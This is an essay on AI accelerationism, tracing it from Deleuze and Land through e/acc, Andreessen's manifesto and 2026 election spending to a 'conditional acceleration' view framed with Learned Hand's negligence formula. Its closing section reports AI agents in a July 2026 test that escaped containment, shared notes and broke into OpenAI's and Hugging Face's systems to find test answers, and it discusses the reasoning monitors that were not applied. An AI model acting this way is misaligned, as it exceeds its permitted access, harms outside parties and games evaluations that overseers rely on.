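# Accelerationism about AI: wanting the benefits while opposing careless development

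## Where the word accelerationism came from and how it reached AI

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up some process of technological or economic change rather than resist it or let it take its own course. The idea began in the 1970s as part of an argument about capitalism, and a critic gave it its name in 2010. Since about 2022, the process has mostly been the development of artificial intelligence. People who argue about how fast AI should advance call themselves or each other accelerationists, and accelerationists call their opponents doomers or decels (short for decelerationists), mostly as insults. Many people fit neither camp because they want the benefits AI might bring, and want them soon, but object to companies building it carelessly.

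### An argument about capitalism

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked what revolutionaries should do about the world market. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from it. Deleuze and Guattari tentatively suggested the opposite, pushing the market's own movement further.

Deleuze and Guattari's reasoning depends on the idea of deterritorialization, which the British philosopher Nick Land explains in engineering terms in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature by correcting every drift. Deleuze and Guattari called that kind of stabilising territorialization. Deterritorialization is the reverse, a process that feeds on its own results and carries a system further and further from where it started. They thought capitalism did this to inherited customs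 and taboos, while also imposing new restraints. They considered accelerating deterritorialization as a way out of capitalism. Karl Marx had made a similar argument in an 1848 speech, when he supported free trade because it "hastens the social revolution". But Deleuze and Guattari posed their version as a question and ended by advising care, as Alex Williams notes in *Escape Velocities*, an essay for the art journal e-flux.

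Land treated the question as an instruction. He taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. The collective mixed French theory with science fiction, the occult and 1990s digital culture. Land describes capitalism as a loop in which commerce pays for industry, industry produces more to sell, and each round makes the next one bigger and faster. Nothing outside the loop gives it a purpose. "It grows in order to grow", he writes, and mankind is only its "temporary host".

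AI was part of this thinking from early on. The philosopher Vincent Lê's essay *The no-human future* (2026) reports that around 1988 Land still put his hopes in an uprising against capitalism. By 1993 he expected an artificial superintelligence, a machine mind beyond any human one, and he thought capitalist technology would undermine humanity's good opinion of itself more thoroughly than any uprising could. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* opens with a line he wrote in the mid-1990s, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". So Land wanted to accelerate capitalism itself, and he did not claim that people would benefit. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of the neoreactionary right, which rejects democracy.

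Land did not call any of this accelerationism at the time. In 2010, the critical theorist Benjamin Noys took the word from a science-fiction novel by Roger Zelazny and used it to criticize Deleuze and Guattari and two of their French contemporaries, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. As Noys read them, they reasoned that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should want more capitalism: "the worse the better". Noys still objects to accelerationism. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) grants that accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology, but complains that they mostly replaced it with an equally uncritical love.

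People on the left then adopted the word as their own. In May 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek published the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back. Companies fought over patents and sold "marginally better consumer gadgetry", and the three-hour working day that the economist John Maynard Keynes had forecast in 1930 never came. Williams and Srnicek wanted the left to take over the machinery of finance, production and logistics rather than smash it, and to run it for common ends using economic modelling and planning. They cited Project Cybersyn, a Chilean experiment in managing an economy by computer. They wanted to accelerate technology to help bring about a society after capitalism in which people work less and govern themselves collectively, but they held that technology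 was "never sufficient without socio-political action".

They also criticized Land for confusing speed with acceleration. A society can move very fast along a course set by the pursuit of profit. Acceleration in their sense includes steering, as in physics, where a change of direction counts as acceleration.

Land replied in 2017 that the distinction was artificial, because anything able to feed acceleration consistently "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". If capital means whatever speeds society up, left-wing accelerationism is impossible by definition, but that doesn't show whether a planned economy could innovate quickly. Land had a stronger argument when he observed that the left version had already dissolved back into ordinary socialist politics. Noys, who is no ally of his, says something close to that in 2025. Later events also weakened Williams and Srnicek's complaint about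 gadgets, because within a decade profit-seeking companies were selling AI systems that could write essays and computer code. Their disagreement with Land survived because people still disagree about whether anyone can steer a technology while speeding it up.

Accelerationism's lineage looks tidier in hindsight than it was at the time. Marx, for example, never thought of himself as part of it. Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian, who edited an anthology of accelerationist writing in 2014, looked for forerunners, and *A Marxist heresy*, a review in the journal Radical Philosophy, calls the result "a kind of intellectual prehistory" for the manifesto.

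A violent far-right movement also uses the name accelerationism. Its followers hope that terrorism will start a racial conflict, bring down society and make way for a white ethnostate. One of them murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. The philosophers described here and the technologists who adopted the word in the 2020s don't share the movement's aim or methods, but Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) concedes that the violent meaning is now better known.

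### From philosophy to AI, 2022 to 2023

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name, which followers shorten to e/acc, is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had become a centre of worry about AI. In July *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the creed as an argument from thermodynamics for letting markets develop technology without central control.

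E/acc owes a small debt to Land. A footnote in the *Notes* credits him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Jezos and bayeslord kept his runaway loop but gave it a happy ending, in which intelligence spreads to the stars, though not necessarily in human bodies. Veterans of the older accelerationist scene were unimpressed. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic reports that many of them immediately saw e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism", then quotes, with some glee, the investor Garry Tan confirming this by saying that he was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc was nonpartisan. Lê is harsher and thinks many later versions of accelerationism badly misunderstand Land. Both judge e/acc by its faithfulness to the earlier philosophy, which probably mattered little to the people adding "e/acc" to their profiles.

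Many of the people who added it did not work on AI, as Nadia Asparouhova points out in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. She traces e/acc's appeal to the years after the 2016 American election, when politicians and the public turned against the technology industry and its workers lost confidence in what they were doing. In e/acc they found encouragement to build things and stop apologising. The same loss of confidence also helped the progress movement, which is the name given to the writers and institutes that answered a 2019 call for a new science of progress. The call came from the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

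After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, outsiders could see what was at stake in the online quarrel. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most advanced AI for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", which leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. Asparouhova finds this historically strange because technologists have usually advocated for what they build, but here they were warning about it before it had done much demonstrable harm. E/acc's adherents found the warnings both strange and dispiriting, and she sees the movement's growth largely as a reaction to them.

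In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the best-known text of that reaction, a manifesto for technological optimism that ends with a list of enemies. Fortune (2023) described it as effective-accelerationist. Andreessen calls the market economy pro-human, but he also names Land, a philosopher who expected nothing human to survive, as a "patron saint" of his thinking (Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*).

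In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Much of the public first heard of the dispute then, and Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says the term "effective accelerationism" entered mainstream use through these events. Fortune (2023) described them as "accelerationist vs. doomer" and argued that OpenAI's founders had built the tension into the organisation by having a non-profit board with a duty to humanity control a subsidiary that could make money for investors. The magazine drew part of its evidence from Andreessen, who posted "E/acc!" that Saturday. He had taken a side a month earlier, so his posts show how one partisan saw the crisis but are weak evidence of why the board dismissed Altman.

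The story also poorly describes some of the most prominent people in the argument. Altman, the accelerationist in this story, had told the Senate that spring that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent harm, and leaders of OpenAI had signed the statement on extinction. The founders of e/acc, on the other side of the supposed divide, kept insisting that they favoured work on making AI reliable. The labels were nevertheless famous by the end of 2023.

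### What the two sides were arguing about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In March 2023 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4, which the open letter used as its benchmark. Newer models soon surpass each frontier model, so a rule that names a particular one quickly becomes outdated.

Several of the companies that train such models aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. A chess or translation program, by contrast, does only one job. Disagreements about when AGI will arrive can come mainly from differences in how people define it.

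Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually intend. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can learn to score well without learning what they wanted. In a weak system this is a nuisance, but the worry grows with the system's abilities and with how much people let it do unsupervised. Hardly anyone opposes alignment research itself. Bayeslord, for example, called it "reliability engineering" and said it was valuable, while wishing defeat on the "apocalyptoids".

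The apocalyptoids fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. After other disasters, such as a crash or a war, the survivors can learn and rebuild. Much of the ordinary case for trying things and fixing them later depends on that chance to recover. People can apply this case to AI if they think it carries no serious existential risk, but not if they think the risk is substantial, however much they like technology.

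Race dynamics explain why careful people might build AI carelessly. Suppose two companies would each like three more months to test a model, but each expects the other to release first and take the customers. Both release early, though neither wanted to, because a company that waited alone would lose customers. OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. According to Fortune, its founders set it up as a non-profit after Google bought the AI company DeepMind for $600 million, because they feared that Google's lead would grow into a monopoly. They meant to make AI safer for everyone, but they also added a competitor to the race.

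Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI as fast as they can, and that competition will correct mistakes better than regulators would. Progressives, meaning supporters of the progress movement rather than the political left, hold that technology has made human life far better and that societies must work to get more of it, by studying what produces progress and removing what blocks it. Cautious people hold that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of controlling it, and that developers should slow down, pause or stop until that changes.

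## Effective accelerationism: the case for speed without conditions

Jezos and bayeslord wrote their case for e/acc as a list of points, "quickly put together" by their own account. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of the energy and use it to maintain and copy themselves. Life began this way.
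2. Intelligence is a faster version of the same process, because a creature that recognises patterns can find resources without waiting for evolution to change its body.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. In a market economy they compete, and resources go to the ones most useful to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
4. A population adapts faster when its members differ more.
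5. Governments that control an economy from the top make its members more alike, and they understand it too poorly to control it well.
6. The universe favours larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy, and people should help this along.
7. So people should leave the free market to discover what a new technology such as AI is good for, and should speed the process up.

Most of these are claims about how the world works, but the sixth is about what people should do. Without it, the policy conclusions don't follow from the physics.

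### The physics, and what follows from it

The first step borrows from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about how lifeless matter might begin to look lifelike. If particles jostle in water under a lamp, some will occasionally form a clump that absorbs light well. The light gives the clump energy to rearrange itself, and the clump sheds that energy into the water as heat. Reversing the change would require the same heat to return from the water at the right moment, which almost never happens. Changes that shed a lot of heat therefore tend to last, and over time the particles may drift into arrangements that absorb light well.

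The mathematical result behind it is that the probability of a change, divided by the probability of its exact reversal, equals e^(ΔS/k). Here ΔS is the total entropy the change produces (roughly, how much energy it spreads out into useless heat) and k is a constant. If ΔS is ten times k, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal.

Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. That goes well beyond the formula, which compares a change with its reversal and doesn't rank different futures. Where matter ends up also depends on where it starts and what stands in the way. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat much faster than the living forest did, but that alone doesn't make a fire the more likely outcome.

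Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", a phrase they put in quotation marks because they mean a statistical tendency. Even if their physics is right, the existence of a tendency doesn't by itself show that anyone should follow it. A reader's comment under their post imagines a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer, explaining that the universe wills her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. Rust and ageing are also physical tendencies, and people sensibly spend a good deal of effort resisting both.

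The philosopher David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century, when he complained that writers moved from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. To reach a claim about what ought to be, e/acc needs a value, such as the belief that more intelligence in the universe is better. Jezos and bayeslord seem to believe that, but a reader can accept or reject it without knowing any thermodynamics, so the physics adds very little to the argument.

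Effective accelerationists also reply, more practically, that holding civilisation still is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". Anyone who wants civilisation to last and agrees that growth makes it sturdier can accept this argument without believing in a cosmic will. It is a better argument, but it supports speed only up to a point. Spending an extra ten years on a dangerous technology would barely delay a civilisation on the timescale of spreading to the stars, but destroying itself would end any chance of getting there. Someone could therefore share e/acc's goal completely and still want AI developers to slow down, if they thought the danger was real.

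### Markets, variance and control

The fourth step rests on a theorem that the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves. Fisher's theorem holds that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the inherited variance in fitness, meaning how widely its members differ in fitness because of their genes. If all the rabbits in a population are equally fit, selection can't raise their average fitness.

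The arithmetic also applies to companies. Suppose half of a market belongs to firms that grow by 10 percent a year and half to firms that don't grow. The average growth rate is 5 percent. After a year, the growing firms hold a little more than half the market, and the average has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the two groups had grown at 4 and 6 percent, the average would have risen by only about a hundredth of a point. Variety in growth rates therefore speeds up selection among firms, as long as each firm keeps its growth rate.

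That condition weakens the comparison, because genes pass from parent to offspring with few changes, while firms replace their managers, copy their rivals and drop strategies that worked last year. These changes may well help firms adapt faster than rabbits do, but Fisher's theorem wouldn't explain why.

Fitness also measures growth, not usefulness. A company can grow because it makes something people need, sells something addictive, or leaves other people to deal with its pollution. The third step assumes that resources go to companies that are useful to civilisation. Most arguments for regulation start from cases where they don't, so an e/acc supporter would have to defend this assumption.

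Selection also reduces the variety it depends on. As the fastest-growing firms take over a market, the survivors resemble each other more and improvement slows, unless newcomers keep adding new ideas. Training a frontier model costs so much that few newcomers can try. A consistent defender of variance might therefore want governments to break up the biggest AI companies. Jezos and bayeslord worry about state control but say much less about a company that grows large enough to exert the same control.

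Their case against central control is stronger than their argument from biology. They write that regulators work from simple models of what a rule will do, that information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole system. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known version of this argument, that no planner can gather what millions of buyers and sellers each know about their own situation. It is a good reason not to let a ministry decide which AI products companies should build.

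Unpredictability is a worse reason to reject every rule. A government can require developers to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons without predicting the whole economy. Aircraft makers must all meet the same structural safety standards, and they still compete over nearly everything else. And if nobody can predict a chaotic system, nobody can predict that it will turn out well. E/acc supporters reply that markets don't depend on prediction because they work by trial and error, but trial and error only works when people survive the errors.

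### Whether humans survive

Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning it doesn't matter to them whether minds run on flesh or machines. Jezos goes further and considers himself a post-humanist. On this view, working to move intelligence into non-biological bodies is one of the best things a person can do.

Their argument gives humans no reason to expect to survive, though they don't say that they want humans to die out. The argument's third step suggests that humans won't survive, because if resources go to whatever uses them best, and machines come to use them better than people do, then resources will go to the machines.

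They reply that this worry is parochial. They expect later generations to see loyalty to the human form much as people now see the belief that the sun goes round the earth. They add that humans would never have existed if every species in our ancestry had feared its own offshoots. That is probably right, though nearly all of those ancestral species are gone. Our successors may find the comparison comforting, but it doesn't help a parent who wants to know whether their children will be alive in thirty years.

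Another worry is that machines could be highly intelligent and feel nothing, so a universe full of them would have nobody to enjoy it. Jezos and bayeslord answer that such "zombie" minds would lose out in evolution to conscious ones. They also posit that consciousness appears once a mind gets large and complex enough, in which case highly intelligent zombies would never exist. If that is wrong, they have given no reason to think that consciousness helps a mind compete. The question matters even to people who don't mind being replaced, because without conscious successors the future would lack the "light of consciousness" that Jezos wants to spread.

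### Andreessen and the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists Jezos and bayeslord first among its patron saints, but it argues from what people gain rather than from physics. Andreessen writes that economic growth can come from a larger population, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he argues, only technology can keep growth going. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2 percent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. If that is right, anyone who blocks an invention mostly hurts the public.

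Andreessen applies this to AI, which he calls a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could do together. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls letting those people die "a form of murder".

He is right that delay harms people. They are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had come sooner. His favourite precedent is nuclear power. He blames its slow spread on the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until there is good evidence that it is safe. He calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

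But the word "any" makes the claim too strong. Andreessen counts the people who die waiting for AI and leaves out those who might die because it came too early. If a hospital puts off using a diagnostic program for a month because the program keeps missing tumours, the delay saves lives. A later section weighs the numbers on whether a longer delay to AI in general would save more people than it kills. "Murder" is also the wrong word, even for a delay based on a mistaken fear. Someone who delays a useful technology because they fear it will hurt people is more like a rescuer who holds back because they think the rescue could endanger bystanders.

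Still, evidence could refute Andreessen's argument, but not the thermodynamic one. He wants AI because he thinks it will help people, and says that "all the machines work for us". If someone showed that six more months of testing would save more lives than the delay would lose, his own reasoning would support waiting.

His list of enemies makes that conversation harder. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, and the names he gives for it include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". These are very different things. Trust and safety is internet companies' term for keeping fraud and abuse off their services. Risk management is ordinary business practice, and the manifesto's web page ends with an example of it, a legal notice from Andreessen's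 firm warning investors that they could lose all their money.

A writer for 404 Media, who expected to be called a decel for saying so, objected that Andreessen was attacking a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of the manifesto's statements but rejected its accelerationism when it came to existential risk from AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered the manifesto with his own programme, which a later section describes.

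### Could either text call a project careless?

Careless development here means building or releasing AI without precautions whose burden is small compared with the expected harm they prevent. A person can call a project careless in this sense only if they care about the harm and are willing to estimate it in advance.

Jezos and bayeslord treat a bad AI product as one more variation that the market will weed out. They could regret a release that left civilisation smaller or less intelligent, but they give nobody the job of looking for that danger beforehand, and they treat people who try as fear-mongers. Both men have elsewhere supported work on making AI reliable, so they are less reckless than their argument, but their argument includes no reason ever to delay a release for that work.

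Andreessen cares about harm. He counts lives, so an AI system that killed more people than it saved would be a failure by his standard. But he lists the usual ways of estimating harm in advance among his enemies, and proposes market discipline instead, in which a seller who lets customers down must improve or go out of business. That works well enough for a chatbot that gives bad answers to paying customers, but it doesn't work when the victims aren't customers. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, they may be satisfied with the product, and the hospital can't pressure the seller by withdrawing its business.

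### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

By 2026 some of the people around e/acc had moved on to building companies and funding politics. Verdon founded Extropic, a start-up working on physics-based computing for AI. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz put money into elections through a network called Leading the Future.

It is a group of super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network launched in August 2025 with $100 million and would side with David Sacks, the White House official for AI and cryptocurrency, who favoured leaving the industry largely alone. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, found from election filings that Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg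 Brockman and his wife Anna had given another $25 million. The network funds Democrats through the committee Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. According to Citation Needed, its founders copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and added a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook for AI that overrides state laws. A donor can want those things without accepting the e/acc notes' claims about thermodynamics, and the programme is much closer to Andreessen's manifesto. It even conflicts with the notes in one respect, because Jezos and bayeslord liked the idea of many small jurisdictions trying out different rules and competing for members. Fifty American states with their own AI laws are closer to that idea than one national rulebook is. Companies reply that a firm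 selling everywhere has to obey all fifty laws at once, so the strictest state ends up setting the rules for everyone. That complaint is reasonable, but it supports uniformity rather than the experimentation Jezos and bayeslord favoured.

In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By 22 June it had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races, WYSU (2026) reported. In one early success, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for a congressional seat in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI.

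The largest fight was the Democratic primary for a New York City seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with large backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to a supporter of AI safety. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, and guessed that the group knew it hadn't caused Bores's loss.

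Spending then slowed. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that AI super PACs on both sides had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. In the end, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

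The network's biggest gamble was the Senate race in South Carolina, where American Mission and a separate super PAC that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost by 51.1 to 46.7 percent to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In Montana, American Mission spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint, who conceded. The network did better in Florida, where Think Big backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz. He kept his seat, although Public First spent more than three times as much on his Republican opponent.

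*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the cryptocurrency and AI networks' combined money in competitive races had gone to losers. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, including candidates of the network that wants stronger safeguards. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats, and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But someone can vote against a data centre because of their electricity bill and have no opinion about how fast AI should improve, so these results are not good evidence that voters rejected accelerationism.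 They do show that spending tens of millions of dollars couldn't make accelerationism popular, and that being publicly linked to the industry's money had become a risk for a candidate.

### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

The movement also lost support inside the industry. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to pace themselves. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. The best-known dissenter was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had come out against slowing down two days earlier. Parekh sides with him. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so Huang had an obvious interest in opposing a slowdown, though Amodei and the others had interests of their own.

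Part of the disagreement is about what "fast" means. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog about an earlier open letter that also called for pacing, says that the letter's opponents want AI to go fast, but by "fast" they mean progress that is very quick by historical standards and still slow enough for people to adjust to. Supporters of pacing expect much faster progress, with a real chance that people lose control of it. If the opponents are right about how quickly AI will improve, there may be little to slow down. Two people who want the same future can therefore disagree about pacing because their forecasts differ.

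In another reply, *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues for a slower pace on accelerationist grounds and sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a military saying that soldiers who hurry make mistakes and lose more time fixing them than they saved. AI companies can lose time in a similar way, since a frightened government can stop them altogether. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. An accelerationist who expects more interruptions like that has a selfish reason to want developers to be careful.

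## Wanting speed and rejecting carelessness: the position defined

Rao favors going slower for a tactical reason, that hurried companies lose time to their own mistakes. Many people who want AI's benefits soon have a more direct reason to want care, because careless AI could hurt people. The term "conditional acceleration" describes their position that AI should advance quickly provided its developers meet stated safety conditions, though no group uses the term for itself.

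The position's closest thing to a self-definition is "safe accelerationism", with the principles "fast, safe and fair". Its adherents want fast progress so that more of the people alive today live longer and better. For safety, they want AI to improve in small steps, with many independent parties measuring what it can do, so that society can learn to handle each version before the next one arrives. For fairness, they want to share the gains and help people who lose their jobs to machines, because those people will otherwise resist and delay progress. They reject a halt because a lack of progress also harms people, but they also reject acceleration regardless of the consequences.

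The position rests on four premises:

1. The benefits of advanced AI are large, and people suffer or die when they come late.
2. Some ways of building AI carry a serious risk of harm.
3. Developers can cut that risk with precautions at a tolerable cost.
4. Accidents provoke a backlash that slows progress.

This position requires believing in both the benefits of AI, which are a reason to hurry, and its risks, which are a reason to attach conditions.

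### Objections to the premises

Delay does harm where the software itself does the work, as in reading scans or translating for a patient, because people go without that help until it arrives. But people who doubt the benefits point out that better models don't automatically help anyone sooner. If an AI system designs a promising drug in a week, doctors still need years of trials to find out whether it works. For drugs, this is a fair point, and it suggests that governments could save more lives by speeding up trials than companies could by speeding up models.

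Others think the risks are speculative, and note that people have feared most new technologies and were usually wrong. A conditional accelerationist can agree about most technologies, because the position assumes only that some ways of building AI are dangerous. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers during badly contained tests. These incidents show that developers can cause harm by leaving out precautions, which is enough to support that assumption, though they don't prove that AI could wipe out humanity.

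The claim about precautions is the weakest of the four. Many cautious people think nobody knows how to control an AI system much more capable than its makers. If they are right, testing and monitoring could make development go more smoothly but would not prevent a disaster. In an early essay, the researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker write that acceleration is good if you think the main questions about alignment already have good answers or are confident that researchers will find them in time. They thought very few people in the effective altruism movement believed that. They also searched for papers from 2021 and found 533 on AI safety, compared with at least 35,000 on AI in general.

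If no practical precaution works, developers haven't met the conditions and shouldn't go ahead. Conditional acceleration then recommends the same thing as the cautious stances, at least for the most capable systems. Its supporters expect the precautions to mostly work, and they should be able to say what would convince them otherwise.

Others object from the opposite direction that many precautions, each a small burden, add up to a large one. The objection has some merit, as paperwork in large organisations shows. The remedy is to weigh the burden of each extra precaution against the harm it prevents that the others don't, which requires a more exact idea of carelessness.

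### What counts as careless

American negligence law has a formula for carelessness. It comes from *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided who should pay for a sunken barge.

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. Two men from a tug readjusted its ropes so the tug could reach another barge, and soon afterwards the ropes gave way. All six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The attendant who should have been aboard had left at five the previous afternoon and had no good excuse for being away.

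Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the injury that would result (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Crews were constantly moving barges around that part of the harbour, often in a hurry, so the court thought it fair to require an attendant during daylight working hours. But Hand added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so attendants could go ashore at times, even though staying aboard would always have been a little safer.

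Hand's P was the chance of the accident, but it is more useful to judge a precaution by how much it would lower that chance. The court reasoned in much the same way when it asked what the attendant could have prevented. The tug's men would have ignored any complaint from him about the ropes, so the owner could recover the whole cost of the collision. But he would have noticed the leak, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

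Leaving out a precaution is careless when B is less than P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is how much it would reduce the probability of harm, and L is the size of that harm.

Suppose a company has just finished training a model. Three more months of testing would cost $2 billion and lower the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent. That reduction would prevent $5 billion of expected loss, so releasing the model without the tests would be careless. The tests would break even if they lowered the chance by 0.4 percentage points. If they lowered it by only 0.3 points, they would prevent $1.5 billion of expected loss, and skipping them would be reasonable.

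If the company used the full 3 percent chance of disaster as P, P × L would be $15 billion, and a $10 billion testing programme would seem worth the money even though it prevented only $5 billion of expected harm.

The burden also has to include what everyone else loses by waiting. If patients and customers would lose $4 billion from a three-month delay, B rises to $6 billion and the company may release the model. So people who care about the victims of delay can't call every skipped precaution careless. A later section discusses how to estimate the losses from delay.

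### Where the formula strains

*United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al*, in the legal casebook H2O, introduces the decision with the question of whether anyone should try to turn reasonable care into algebra. The algebra is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows P, the probability of harm. A new model has no history from which to estimate it, unlike a harbour with a long record of broken moorings.

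The formula still helps settle some disagreements, because people can disagree widely about P and agree about what to do. In the invented case, the release is careless whether testing would cut the risk by half a point or by two points. But someone else might estimate a hundredth of a point, and the formula can't be used to refute that. A company that wants to release its model has a motive to choose the low number, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company make the estimate.

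Irreversible losses cause a different problem. The multiplication treats a certain loss of $5 billion and a 1 percent chance of losing $500 billion as equally bad. That is reasonable for losses that people can repair or insure, since good and bad luck average out over many decisions. But if every new model carried a 1 percent chance of permanent catastrophe, fifty models would carry about a 40 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, and later good outcomes could not make up for it.

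If L includes everyone who might ever live, it becomes so large that even a tiny P justifies almost any burden, including giving up AI for good. Few people accept that conclusion, especially among those who want AI soon. A conditional accelerationist needs a separate rule for permanent catastrophes, such as a limit on their total probability that stays fixed however large the benefits. Where to set that limit depends partly on how much the lives of distant generations count, which no formula for negligence can determine.

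The formula also leaves out who bears the losses. Suppose that skipping a precaution saves a company $6 billion and exposes strangers to $5 billion of expected losses. Under Hand's formula the company isn't careless, yet the strangers gain nothing and didn't agree to the risk. Making the company liable for all the harm would help, since the victims would be compensated, and the company would still come out $1 billion ahead on average. But few companies could pay $500 billion, and compensation can't help people who have died. For the worst risks, the people exposed need some say beforehand, through a government if nothing better is available.

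### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Some of the AI agents escaped their closed test environment, shared notes with each other, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to find answers to the test. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

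Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The negligence test depends on whether OpenAI left out a precaution that was worth taking, and most of the evidence comes from the company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI already had monitors that read an AI agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The monitoring it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

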